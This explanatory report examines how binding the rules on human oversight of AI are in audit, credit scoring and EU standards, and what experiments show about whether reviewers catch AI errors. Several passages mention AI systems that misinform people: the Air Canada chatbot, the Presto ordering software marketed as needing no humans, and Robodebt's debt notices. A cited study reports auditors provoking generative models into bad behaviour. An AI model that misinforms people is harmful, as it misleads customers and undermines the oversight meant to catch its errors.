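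Checking a few low-scoring contracts at random as well would achieve little on a single audit. If 30 of the 1,880 contracts the tool did not select were risky, a random check of 20 would find none of them about 72% of the time. Across 100 similar audits, the same check would find about 32 risky contracts. The firm can therefore learn how often its tool misses risky contracts much more easily than any one audit team can. The FRC recognises that, without contract-by-contract review, confidence in the tool has to come largely from how it performs in testing.

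### What to write down, and where

The FRC's earlier guidance, *AI in audit* (2025), is mainly about records. It covers AI more broadly, including older machine-learning tools as well as language models. When a firm uses a tool in more audits, it can keep more of the tool's documentation centrally. A tool built for one client needs more explanation in that client's audit file, the record that supports the auditor's opinion.

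| Subject | Kept centrally | Kept on the audit file |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | Its purpose, how it works in outline and the type of technology | A short description, the version, and any settings, data or prompts the team supplied |
| When to use it | The criteria for appropriate use | How the team judged that the audit met them, including the quality of the data |
| Whether it works | How the firm developed, tested and governs it | Evidence that the firm approved it, unless it is approved for every audit |
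| How to use the results | Training, ways to reduce automation bias, and how the tool explains its outputs | How the team used the results to reach a conclusion or plan further work |

The FRC expects firms to keep central records for every kind of AI tool they use on audits, but the right-hand column applies only to tools that assess risks or gather audit evidence. A chatbot that answers questions about the firm's audit manual may need no entry on the file. If auditors check everything a research tool produces against its sources, they may need to record less about the tool. The FRC wants to prevent excessive paperwork, which takes time away from the audit.

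When an audit firm buys an AI tool, the vendor may not reveal how it developed or tested the tool. The firm can then rely on an independent assurance opinion for some of the missing information, but it still has to show that its use of the tool meets auditing and ethical standards.

An example from the FRC shows why the explanation matters. A tool for testing *journals*, the individual entries in a company's ledger, flags some entries because their values are unusual for entries with the same description. The auditors find that these values are correct and realise that the unflagged entries with that description might be the odd ones. The company had described those entries wrongly, but the transactions were genuine. If the tool had only listed suspicious entries, the auditors might have cleared them without checking the others.

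An approximate explanation of which features made an entry look unusual can be enough for this, without a full account of the tool's inner workings.

### What the largest firms did not measure

In June 2025 the FRC also published its *Thematic Review* (2025) of how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools. All six had an approval process and tested whether their tools worked as intended, though some lacked a formal written policy.

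None of the firms formally measured how the tools affected the quality of its audits. They mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, and usually did so to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets, but a tool can be widely used without finding more misstatements. The FRC encouraged the firms to develop measures of quality so that they could identify tools that were not having the desired effect.

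The review had other findings that matter for AI:

- Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the approval documents. Others said they covered them in training or guidance.
- Some older tools had never gone through the formal process.
- The firms generally relied on a tool's owner to notice when a change called for a new approval. One firm required a new approval at least every three years.
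- They were still planning the extra checks that AI needs, although some AI tools were already in use on audits.

These findings are somewhat dated, because the firms supplied their answers in the second quarter of 2024. Generative AI was then limited to assistants such as chatbots, and the firms may have improved their monitoring since. But the 2026 guidance makes the gap in monitoring more important, because a firm that reduces human review on the grounds that a tool is reliable should know how reliable the tool remains after approval.

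The 2026 guidance lists monitoring among the things a firm can do, but says only that it "may provide valuable information". A firm could collect some of that information with little extra work when it tries out a tool with a few teams, because those teams often carry out the traditional procedure in full at the same time. Recording what each method found and missed would let the firm compare them directly.

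The FRC said that its 2026 guidance was not a response to quality problems it had identified. This offers some reassurance, because its inspectors examine audits directly. But they are unlikely to see that a tool missed contracts when the audit file covers only those the tool selected.

### When the auditor's tool helps the client

In November 2026 the FRC published further guidance on auditors' use of technology, which *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) describes as intended to help firms stay independent while they use AI tools. An AI tool may find things the company would like to know, such as supplier invoices it has paid twice. The regulator warned that sharing such findings can threaten an auditor's integrity, objectivity and independence, but it did not ban the use of AI (Wraight, 2026, *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived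 insights*).

Auditors routinely tell a company about errors they find. But if the audit firm sent the finance department a list of suspicious payments every week, the company might start to rely on the list as one of its own controls. The auditor would then have to assess a control that the audit firm was helping to run.

### The American rules

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States. In July 2024 its staff published a report on generative AI, based on conversations with audit firms and companies. The firms were using generative AI mostly for administration and research, such as drafting documents and searching their own guidance. They told the staff that people remained responsible for the results and that supervisors should review AI-assisted work as carefully as any other. The report created no new duties.

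In 2024 the PCAOB amended its binding standards to address *technology-assisted analysis*, in which auditors use software to analyse large amounts of electronic data. The amendments apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so firms are now using them for most companies' 2026 accounts. The amendments add requirements for auditors in two situations.

If auditors use criteria to select items to investigate, as the contract tool does, they must consider what those items indicate beyond the individual case. Ten unexpected refund clauses, for example, might point to a new risk or a faulty control, and the auditors might have to change their plan. The other situation arises when a company gives its auditor electronic information that the company received from an outside source, such as a file of bank transactions. The auditor must evaluate whether the file is reliable,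 which includes understanding where it came from and how the company handled it. According to the Center for Audit Quality, a US industry body, the PCAOB issued a policy statement in September 2025 in which it stressed that this requirement is principles-based and scalable (CAQ 2025).

These rules apply whether or not the software uses AI, and they don't specify how a person should review a language model's output. The PCAOB's new leaders dropped most of its pending projects. They kept only the technology project from the 2025 agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) describes that project as research into what the board may need to do about the growing use of technology by auditors and the people who prepare accounts.

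The board updated its agendas again on 1 October. This followed its first public comment period on them, according to Hagy (2026) in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page lists one recently completed project, a set of amendments to QC 1000, the standard on how firms manage the quality of their work. The amendments take effect on 15 December 2026. QC 1000 covers firms' technology in general, so the United States still has no auditing standard specifically for AI.

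The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, believes AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood (2026), *PCAOB's Logothetis*). The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, sets standards for audits of private companies in the US. In October 2026 it issued guidance to help auditors assess the implications of AI in their own work and in companies' financial reporting (Umesh (2026), *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). Companies' use of AI matters because an auditor may use an AI tool to check figures that the company's own AI produced.

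### International standards on auditing and ethics

Many countries base their rules for auditors on the auditing standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) and the code of ethics of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). These texts bind auditors only where a country or professional body adopts them. The UK has its own versions of the auditing standards, which have "(UK)" in their names.

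The IAASB has no separate standard on AI. Its quality management standard, ISQM 1, requires firms to obtain or develop suitable technology, maintain it and use it properly. ISA 220 makes the partner in charge responsible for directing, supervising and reviewing the audit. Its explanatory material lists automation bias among the unconscious biases that can impair an auditor's judgement. This material helps auditors interpret their duties but adds no requirements. The board has been revising its standards on audit evidence, partly to account for new technology.

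The IESBA's ethics code is more direct. Under revisions made in April 2023, most of which took effect in December 2024, an accountant who intends to use the output of technology must determine whether that use is appropriate for the purpose. Relevant factors include how heavily the accountant will rely on the output, whether anyone has tested the technology for that purpose, and whether the accountant can understand and explain it or consult someone who can. This duty is binding under the code and applies to both chatbots and spreadsheets.

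The code also addresses independence. A firm that sells or licenses technology to an audit client may be providing a service that the independence rules restrict, even if none of its staff do the work.

### Which duties are binding

An auditor in the UK must follow the auditing standards but may depart from the FRC's guidance on AI. The FRC says in *AI in audit* that it will assess firms only against the quality management and auditing standards. When it announced that guidance, the FRC (2025) described it as "not prescriptive" and said it added no new regulatory requirements. The law firm DAC Beachcroft likewise reads the 2026 text as an explanation of how existing rules apply.

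| What the auditor or firm should do | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain, maintain and use suitable technology | ISQM (UK) 1 | Binding in the UK |
| Take responsibility for the quality of the audit | ISQM (UK) 1 for the firm, ISA (UK) 220 for the partner | Binding in the UK |
| Keep records that let an experienced auditor understand the work | ISA (UK) 230 | Binding in the UK |
| Certify AI tools, choose control points and decide how much to review | FRC guidance of March 2026 | Advice |
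| Divide records about AI tools between central documents and the audit file | FRC guidance of June 2025 | Advice |
| Evaluate electronic information that a company received from outside | PCAOB standard AS 1105 | Binding for audits of US-listed companies |
| Determine whether a technology's output is fit for the purpose | IESBA code | Binding where adopted |

Auditors' binding duties are general, and the more specific ones are only advisory. In the minutes example, the hypothetical firm requires its staff to read any document an AI tool has summarised, but no auditing standard requires this. Another firm could choose a different check, but it would still have to show that it had obtained enough good evidence. Guidance can also matter when inspectors ask a firm to justify its choice.

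### Clear rules or room for judgement

The FRC leaves nearly every important choice to professional judgement, including how many errors are tolerable, where to put the control points and how thoroughly to review. It has good reason to, because tools differ greatly. A rule that auditors must check every output would make the contract tool pointless and add nothing for the minutes tool, where the auditor reads everything anyway. A fixed rule could also be out of date within months. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who sat on the working group behind the guidance, points out that no firm can guarantee the right output every time because the possible inputs are so varied.

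The case for clearer rules is strongest for firms that must make these judgements with little help. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Ian Pay, who leads data analytics work at the chartered accountants' institute, notes that the guidance assumes firms have teams of technology and methodology specialists. Smaller firms don't, and rely on outside suppliers. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, wanted more on what to ask those suppliers, since most AI in audit comes as a new feature in software firms already use. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* confirms that the main intended readers were the central teams that develop such tools, and that the FRC's working group represented eight audit firms.

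Clark also complained that the guidance dealt with automation bias in a single paragraph. That is slightly unfair, because the FRC also mentions it when discussing review, control points and the minutes example. But these are mostly reminders to be aware of the bias, and the FRC gives far more detail on designing prompts and choosing models. An auditor who knows about automation bias may still accept a fluent, confident summary that is wrong, and whether human reviewers catch such errors is a question for experiments.

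Two firms could approve the same contract tool after one decides that it may miss 10% of the risky contracts and the other accepts 40%, and both could call the decision professional judgement. Auditors already face a similar problem with materiality, the size of error that matters. Standards require them to set and record a figure, but don't fix one figure for every company. The FRC could treat AI tools in the same way, by asking each firm to write down the error rate it will accept for a particular use, explain why, and check the tool against that figure once it is in service. This would leave firms free to choose their methods and error rates while giving inspectors a definite figure to test.

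## How far is the guidance binding?

Most guidance on human oversight falls between laws such as the GDPR, which a bank must follow, and the OECD AI Principles, which it can ignore and risk only criticism. This guidance has no legal force of its own but can gain some if a statute rewards companies that follow it, a judge or inspector uses it to interpret a binding rule, a customer writes it into a contract, or a company publicly claims to follow it. For a credit-scoring system in December 2026, the binding rules are mostly general laws on data protection and lending, and nearly all the detailed instructions on supervising the system are still advice.

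### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

Among the voluntary texts, harmonised standards come closest to law. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard gains a *presumption of conformity* with the requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the authorities then bear the burden of proving that the system does not comply.

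Suppose a German authority doubts that loan officers can interpret the software company's scores. If the company had followed a cited standard on oversight, the authority would have to show where the design fell short of Article 14. Without such a standard, the company would have to show that its own solution was good enough. The presumption would not help the bank, whose duties come from Article 26.

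The European Commission described how a standard reaches this point in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. It made its first request on AI in 2023 and replaced it in 2025.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, drafts the standard. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers, but they neither draft nor vote.
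3. The standards bodies invite public comments and approve the text.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and with its request.
5. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins.
6. The European Parliament or a member state can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission assesses standards with a checklist that it agreed with the standards bodies. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This last criterion fits human oversight badly. A standard can specify a screen that shows the reasons for a score, but the bank decides whether the officer has the training and time to read them. So even a good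 standard on Article 14 would leave much of what makes oversight work outside the presumption of conformity.

### The first cited standard leaves out Article 14

EN 18286:2026, on quality management for AI providers, is the first AI Act standard to complete this process. The standards bodies approved it in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists 14 October 2026 as the date of its legal effect, after the Commission published its decision to cite the standard.

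The standard covers Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This includes written procedures for designing and testing a product, managing data and dealing with faults after a sale. CEN-CENELEC says the standard also addresses human oversight, but complying with it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 14. A software company needs the separate oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, for that presumption, and it was still a draft in October.

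EN 18286 changes little so far for the credit-scoring company, because Article 17 does not apply to its product until December 2027, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says that "This standard changes everything". There is also some doubt about whether the standard can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission described Article 40 as giving a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which excludes Article 17. The Commission evidently believes that a standard can give one for Article 17 too, since it considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could do so. It rejected that standard because the two texts differ in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. A court might still read Article 40 more narrowly.

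### When the Commission can write the rules itself

Under Article 41, the Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called *common specifications*, if the standards bodies refuse a request or miss its deadline, or if their standards depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. A system that follows these specifications gains the same presumption. They constrain providers more than standards do, because a provider that chooses another solution must justify it as at least equivalent.

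The AI standards were late enough for the Commission to consider common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The EU postponed the duties instead.

The Commission has since proposed replacing the EU's general law on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems that prompted the proposal. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have resolved part of this uncertainty.

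### Private authors and public law

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt, and sued the supplier after the floors and ceilings cracked. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text that a private body had written. In 2016, the Court of Justice ruled that it could, because a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" (case C-613/14).

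The Court also held that the presumption did not determine whether the stone was fit for sale under the contract, which remained a question of Irish law. By the same reasoning, a bank could probably sue over a useless scoring system even if it conformed to a cited standard.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to know what the law requires of them. The European Commission (2024) acknowledged this ruling when it updated its list of standards for medical devices. Anyone should therefore be able to obtain EN 18286 from the Commission on request.

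The Commission reads the ruling as not covering drafts or minutes of meetings, because they have no legal effect. That reading is defensible, but it means the public has a right to see a standard only after the committee has made all the important choices.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained about this to the Ombudsman. It argued that if standards are part of the law, the public should know who writes them and whom those people represent. It also said that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. The underlying objection is that private committees settle questions about people's rights. If a standard accepts a weekly check of refused loans where a daily one is feasible, borrowers lose some protection without a vote by any legislature.

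The Commission replied that industry's technical knowledge is essential and that companies are the main users of standards. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. ANEC, a European consumer group, has experts in every working group, and a small-business association leads the group on quality management. The Commission also pointed to its own review and to the right of Parliament and member states to object.

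These safeguards answer part of the complaint, because a public authority decides whether a standard gains legal effect. But the Commission says it may not interfere with technical content once a standard meets its legal aims, and a technical choice such as how often to check refusals can affect people's rights. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting, while the EU gives the European trade union confederation about €366,000 a year for its work on standards in all fields. Outsiders cannot easily check the number either, because even the committee's private online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

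In April 2026 the Ombudsman asked to discuss whether the Commission had legal means of requiring more transparency (Anjinho, 2026). The inquiry ended on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed two days later. The Commission can decline such a request because the Ombudsman cannot enforce it.

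### Recommendations that judges must consider

EU recommendations are not binding, but national courts must take them into consideration, especially where they clarify national law or supplement binding EU rules. The Court of Justice established this in 1989 in *Grimaldi* (C-322/88). A worker in Belgium had sought compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. He relied on recommendations in which the Commission had proposed a European list, but the Court held that they gave him no enforceable rights.

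A judge can consider a recommendation and still decide against it. *Grimaldi* also concerns recommendations by EU institutions, so it does not oblige a German court to consider those of the OECD or UNESCO. It is doubtful whether the ruling covers the 2019 ethics guidelines, because an expert group wrote them. No known judgment applies *Grimaldi* to human oversight of AI.

### Guidance that interprets a binding rule

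Regulators' guidance can influence a case even without such a duty. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown this involvement to be much more than symbolic, so the drivers had a right to information about the automated decisions. European data protection guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR draw the same distinction between symbolic and real involvement.

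Guidance may soon have a similar role under the AI Act. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a system stays high-risk if a company adds a human reviewer to escape the Act but the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the system's output.

Guidance can also matter in inspections, such as the FRC's inspections of audit firms, but no known FRC sanction has depended on its AI guidance. European banks face stronger pressure, because EU law requires them and their supervisors to "make every effort to comply" with European Banking Authority guidelines, including those on lending, which cover automated credit models. A national supervisor that does not intend to comply must give its reasons.

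Under rules they adopted in 2021, American bank regulators do not take enforcement action against a bank merely for departing from supervisory guidance. An examiner who finds that nobody monitors a scoring model must identify a breach of law or an unsafe practice to justify enforcement action.

### Statutes that reward a framework

A legislature can also leave a framework voluntary but give companies that follow it a legal advantage, often called a *safe harbour*. Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law, for example, gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

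Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a few practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

To use the defence, a company must find the problem itself as well as follow the framework. The defence matters less to many lenders, because a federally insured bank counts as complying with the Texas ban on discrimination if it obeys the banking laws. No court is known to have ruled on the defence.

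### Contracts can make advice binding

A buyer can turn almost any guidance into a legal duty by including it in a contract. M-25-22, the White House memorandum on buying AI, requires US agencies' contracts to support compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact AI, which otherwise bind only the agencies. A procurement community supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for public buyers, including one on human oversight. These clauses bind a supplier only once it has signed a contract containing them.

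Such promises are hard to enforce because the buyer cannot easily see whether oversight works. A bank can check that a supplier employs reviewers, but not whether they would still notice a serious error after a year in which the system was nearly always right. Bauer analyses one solution, in which the supplier agrees to pay a fixed sum if its human fallback fails. The sum has to exceed the loss because some failures are impossible to prove:

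- If a failure costs €100,000 and the bank can prove half of such failures, the payment must be €200,000 to compensate the bank on average (€100,000 / 0.5).
- If the system and the tools for checking it share the same underlying model, they may share errors, which makes failures harder to prove. If the bank can prove only 40% of failures, the payment rises to €250,000.

Courts may refuse to enforce such large sums. American courts generally compare the payment with the loss. Since a UK Supreme Court ruling in 2015, English courts have instead asked whether the payment is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, which leaves more room for large payments. German law does not let merchants ask a court to reduce a penalty they agreed to. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has accepted preserving human expertise as a legitimate interest. For now, the idea is more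 useful for explaining why oversight promises are weak than for strengthening them.

### The standard of care in negligence

People who sue for negligence must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Published guidance can help them show what a careful company would have done. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, for instance, has treated DIN technical standards as particularly suitable for determining what safety requires. A defendant who followed a standard can also cite that as evidence of reasonable care, but may still lose.

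No known judgment has used guidance on AI oversight to set the standard of care. The closest example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. A British Columbia tribunal found, without relying on an AI framework, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and awarded the customer about C$800.

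A refused borrower would have a harder case. Courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and the borrower would have to prove that proper oversight would have led to a loan. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to prove that complex software was defective, but it covers injury, property damage and loss of data, not refused credit. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025.

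### False claims about oversight

A voluntary promise can become a legal risk once a company publicly claims to keep it. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering software eliminated the need for human order-takers. People were intervening in the vast majority of orders. A bank that told investors that a person reviewed every refusal, when nobody did, could face the same kind of action.

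Falsely claiming to have joined a voluntary scheme carries a similar risk. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that falsely claimed to participate in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe. EU consumer law bans businesses from falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct. The White House Accord is also voluntary, but a signatory that lied to investors about hiring an outside auditor could break securities law. A signatory that openly admitted it had not hired one would probably face only political and public pressure.

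### One scoring system in three countries

Suppose banks in Germany, the UK and the US use the same credit-scoring system on 6 December 2026, and each lets it refuse some loan applications by itself. The table shows the main rules relevant to oversight and contestability.

| | Binds now | Will bind from a known date | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | GDPR rules on automated decisions; duty to support staff's AI literacy; the right to human intervention under the consumer credit directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026 | From 2 December 2027, the AI Act's duties on oversight design, overseers and quality management, unless the exemption for existing systems applies | EN 18286, with a presumption of conformity; the European Banking Authority's guidelines, with a duty to make every effort to comply; the 2019 ethics guidelines |
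| UK | Data protection safeguards, including human intervention; equality law; the financial regulator's duty on firms to deliver good outcomes for consumers | No general duty of AI oversight has a start date | The government's five principles, which reach banks through regulators; the ICO's guidance on automated decisions |
| US | Federal bans on credit discrimination; a duty to give specific reasons for a refusal; the right to dispute errors in a credit report | No general federal duty of AI oversight for private lenders has a start date | NIST's framework, with a possible defence in Texas; bank regulators' guidance on managing models |

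The German and British borrowers can demand that a person reconsider the refusal. An American borrower can learn the main reasons for the refusal and have a credit agency investigate a debt she has already repaid, but she has no general federal right to make the bank's staff reconsider her application.

None of the binding rules in the table sets a maximum number of files per reviewer or an error rate at which the bank must stop using the system. The German bank could already require its supplier by contract to meet the draft oversight standard, and that requirement would be enforceable long before the standard had any effect under the AI Act.

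## Do human overseers catch AI errors?

Human overseers catch some AI errors, but not reliably. In experiments, reviewers miss many of an AI system's errors and also overturn outputs that were right. People working with AI usually do better than people alone, but on average they do worse than the better of the two alone. The EU AI Act and similar rules still rely on human overseers to reduce harm. The best evidence that overseers can do so comes from a child protection trial in which social workers had information about families that the algorithm lacked.

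Gaube and colleagues distinguish three possible goals of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails. In *error detection*, a person finds and corrects bad outputs. *Synergy* requires the person to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that the person and system together outperform either alone. Much of the guidance calls only for error detection, but a loan officer who corrects 50 wrong decisions and overturns 60 right ones leaves applicants worse off overall.

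### Hiring and lending with biased advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

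First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes and, in a separate game, chose how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict these results from the applicants' characteristics. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models, and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well. The researchers warned those who used a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

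Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The generic models strongly favoured men, and professionals who saw their advice ended up discriminating against women. Advice from the fair models removed the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair model than a generic one.

However, the professionals often went against the models' advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either type of model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to disregard an output. These professionals disregarded much of the advice, but that did not stop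 the models' bias from affecting whom they chose.

Adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a real job. The experiment also paid people for picking good performers rather than for being fair, though real employers may do the same. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

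In an experiment at the University of Washington, people followed biased advice more closely. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Their choices mirrored the bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The two experiments differ on how readily people defer to AI, but human judgement did not filter out the discrimination in either.

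### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers can follow wrong advice, which researchers call an error of *commission*, or miss a problem that the system did not flag, an error of *omission*. Expertise only partly protects against these errors. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience.

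Other evidence suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias in their own work than the average experiment implies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four studies all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Experiments with crowdworkers may therefore exaggerate how often a loan officer would defer to an automated score.

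Explanations of an AI's output can help or hinder overseers in catching its errors. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily readable explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. For example, a loan officer can check the statement "refused because of an unpaid debt of €900" by opening the account, but a chart showing that payment history took 40 points off the applicant's score may only make that score look more authoritative.

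In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on reviewing AI suggestions, participants corrected the AI less often when a correction took extra effort. Their attitudes towards AI predicted their success better than demographics did.

The evidence on time pressure is thinner. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper on aviation, which notes that urgency can make automation bias worse. It also describes two government systems in which workload or targets undermined review:

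- *Polish job centres, 2014 to 2019.* An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.
- *Robodebt in Australia, 2016 to 2019.* Software compared benefit claimants' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Many employees processed the notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

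Neither case isolates the effect of time, because staff also faced pressure from their managers. An experiment that gave similar reviewers either 30 seconds or five minutes to check the same files would measure that effect better.

There is reasonable evidence that people over-rely on AI less if they must decide before they see its recommendation. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. A bank could hide the AI's score until the officer has recorded a provisional decision. This takes longer because the officer has to assess the whole application.

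AI assistance can also make people better at finding faults. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) tested 71 auditors of generative AI, whose job was to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Help from AI agents raised their average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each auditor tried a wider range of attacks, though the agents' suggestions could also narrow what the auditors explored next. These auditors were looking for faults, so the result is weak evidence of whether an auditor of company accounts would notice that an AI summary of board minutes had left out a lawsuit.

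### How review can add errors

Some simple arithmetic shows why catching half of a system's errors may not be enough. Suppose a system decides *N* cases and gets a share *e* of them wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of those errors, but also wrongly overturn a share *f* of the correct outputs. The number of errors left is:

*N*[*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

In an invented example, a bank's system decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 3% wrong, or 300. The bank's officers correct half of these errors, which leaves 150, but they also overturn 2% of the 9,700 correct decisions, which adds 194. The bank ends up with 344 errors, 44 more than without human review.

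Review reduces errors only if the officers correct more than they introduce, so *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*d* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The better the system, the harder this condition is to meet:

| System's error rate | How many times larger *d* must be than *f* | Highest tolerable *f* if reviewers catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
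| 10% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 3% | 32 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |

Put more simply, review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are right. In the example, officers override 344 decisions and are right in 150 cases, or 44%. A bank could therefore learn whether review helps by rechecking a sample of overrides, without working out the system's error rate.

This counts all errors equally. If wrongly refusing a loan does much more harm than wrongly granting one, officers might reduce total harm even while increasing the number of errors. In the example, they would do so if the errors they corrected were on average at least 1.3 times as harmful as those they introduced (194 / 150).

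The officers would also do better if they reviewed fewer cases. Suppose the system can pick out 1,000 doubtful applications that contain 200 of its 300 errors. If officers reviewed only those, with the same skill, they would correct 100 errors and introduce 16. That would leave 216 errors in total, including 100 among the 9,000 applications that nobody would review.

### When people and AI together do better

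The largest summary of experiments is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026). In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers found a similar pattern in 2024 for mostly older kinds of AI, which are closer to a credit-scoring model than generative AI is.

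The results varied widely. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. This is compatible with the antidepressant experiment, because an explanation can help people use good advice but can also make bad advice more persuasive. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these are correlations. Their measures of performance also include speed and creative quality, so the averages are not estimates of how many errors a reviewer would catch.

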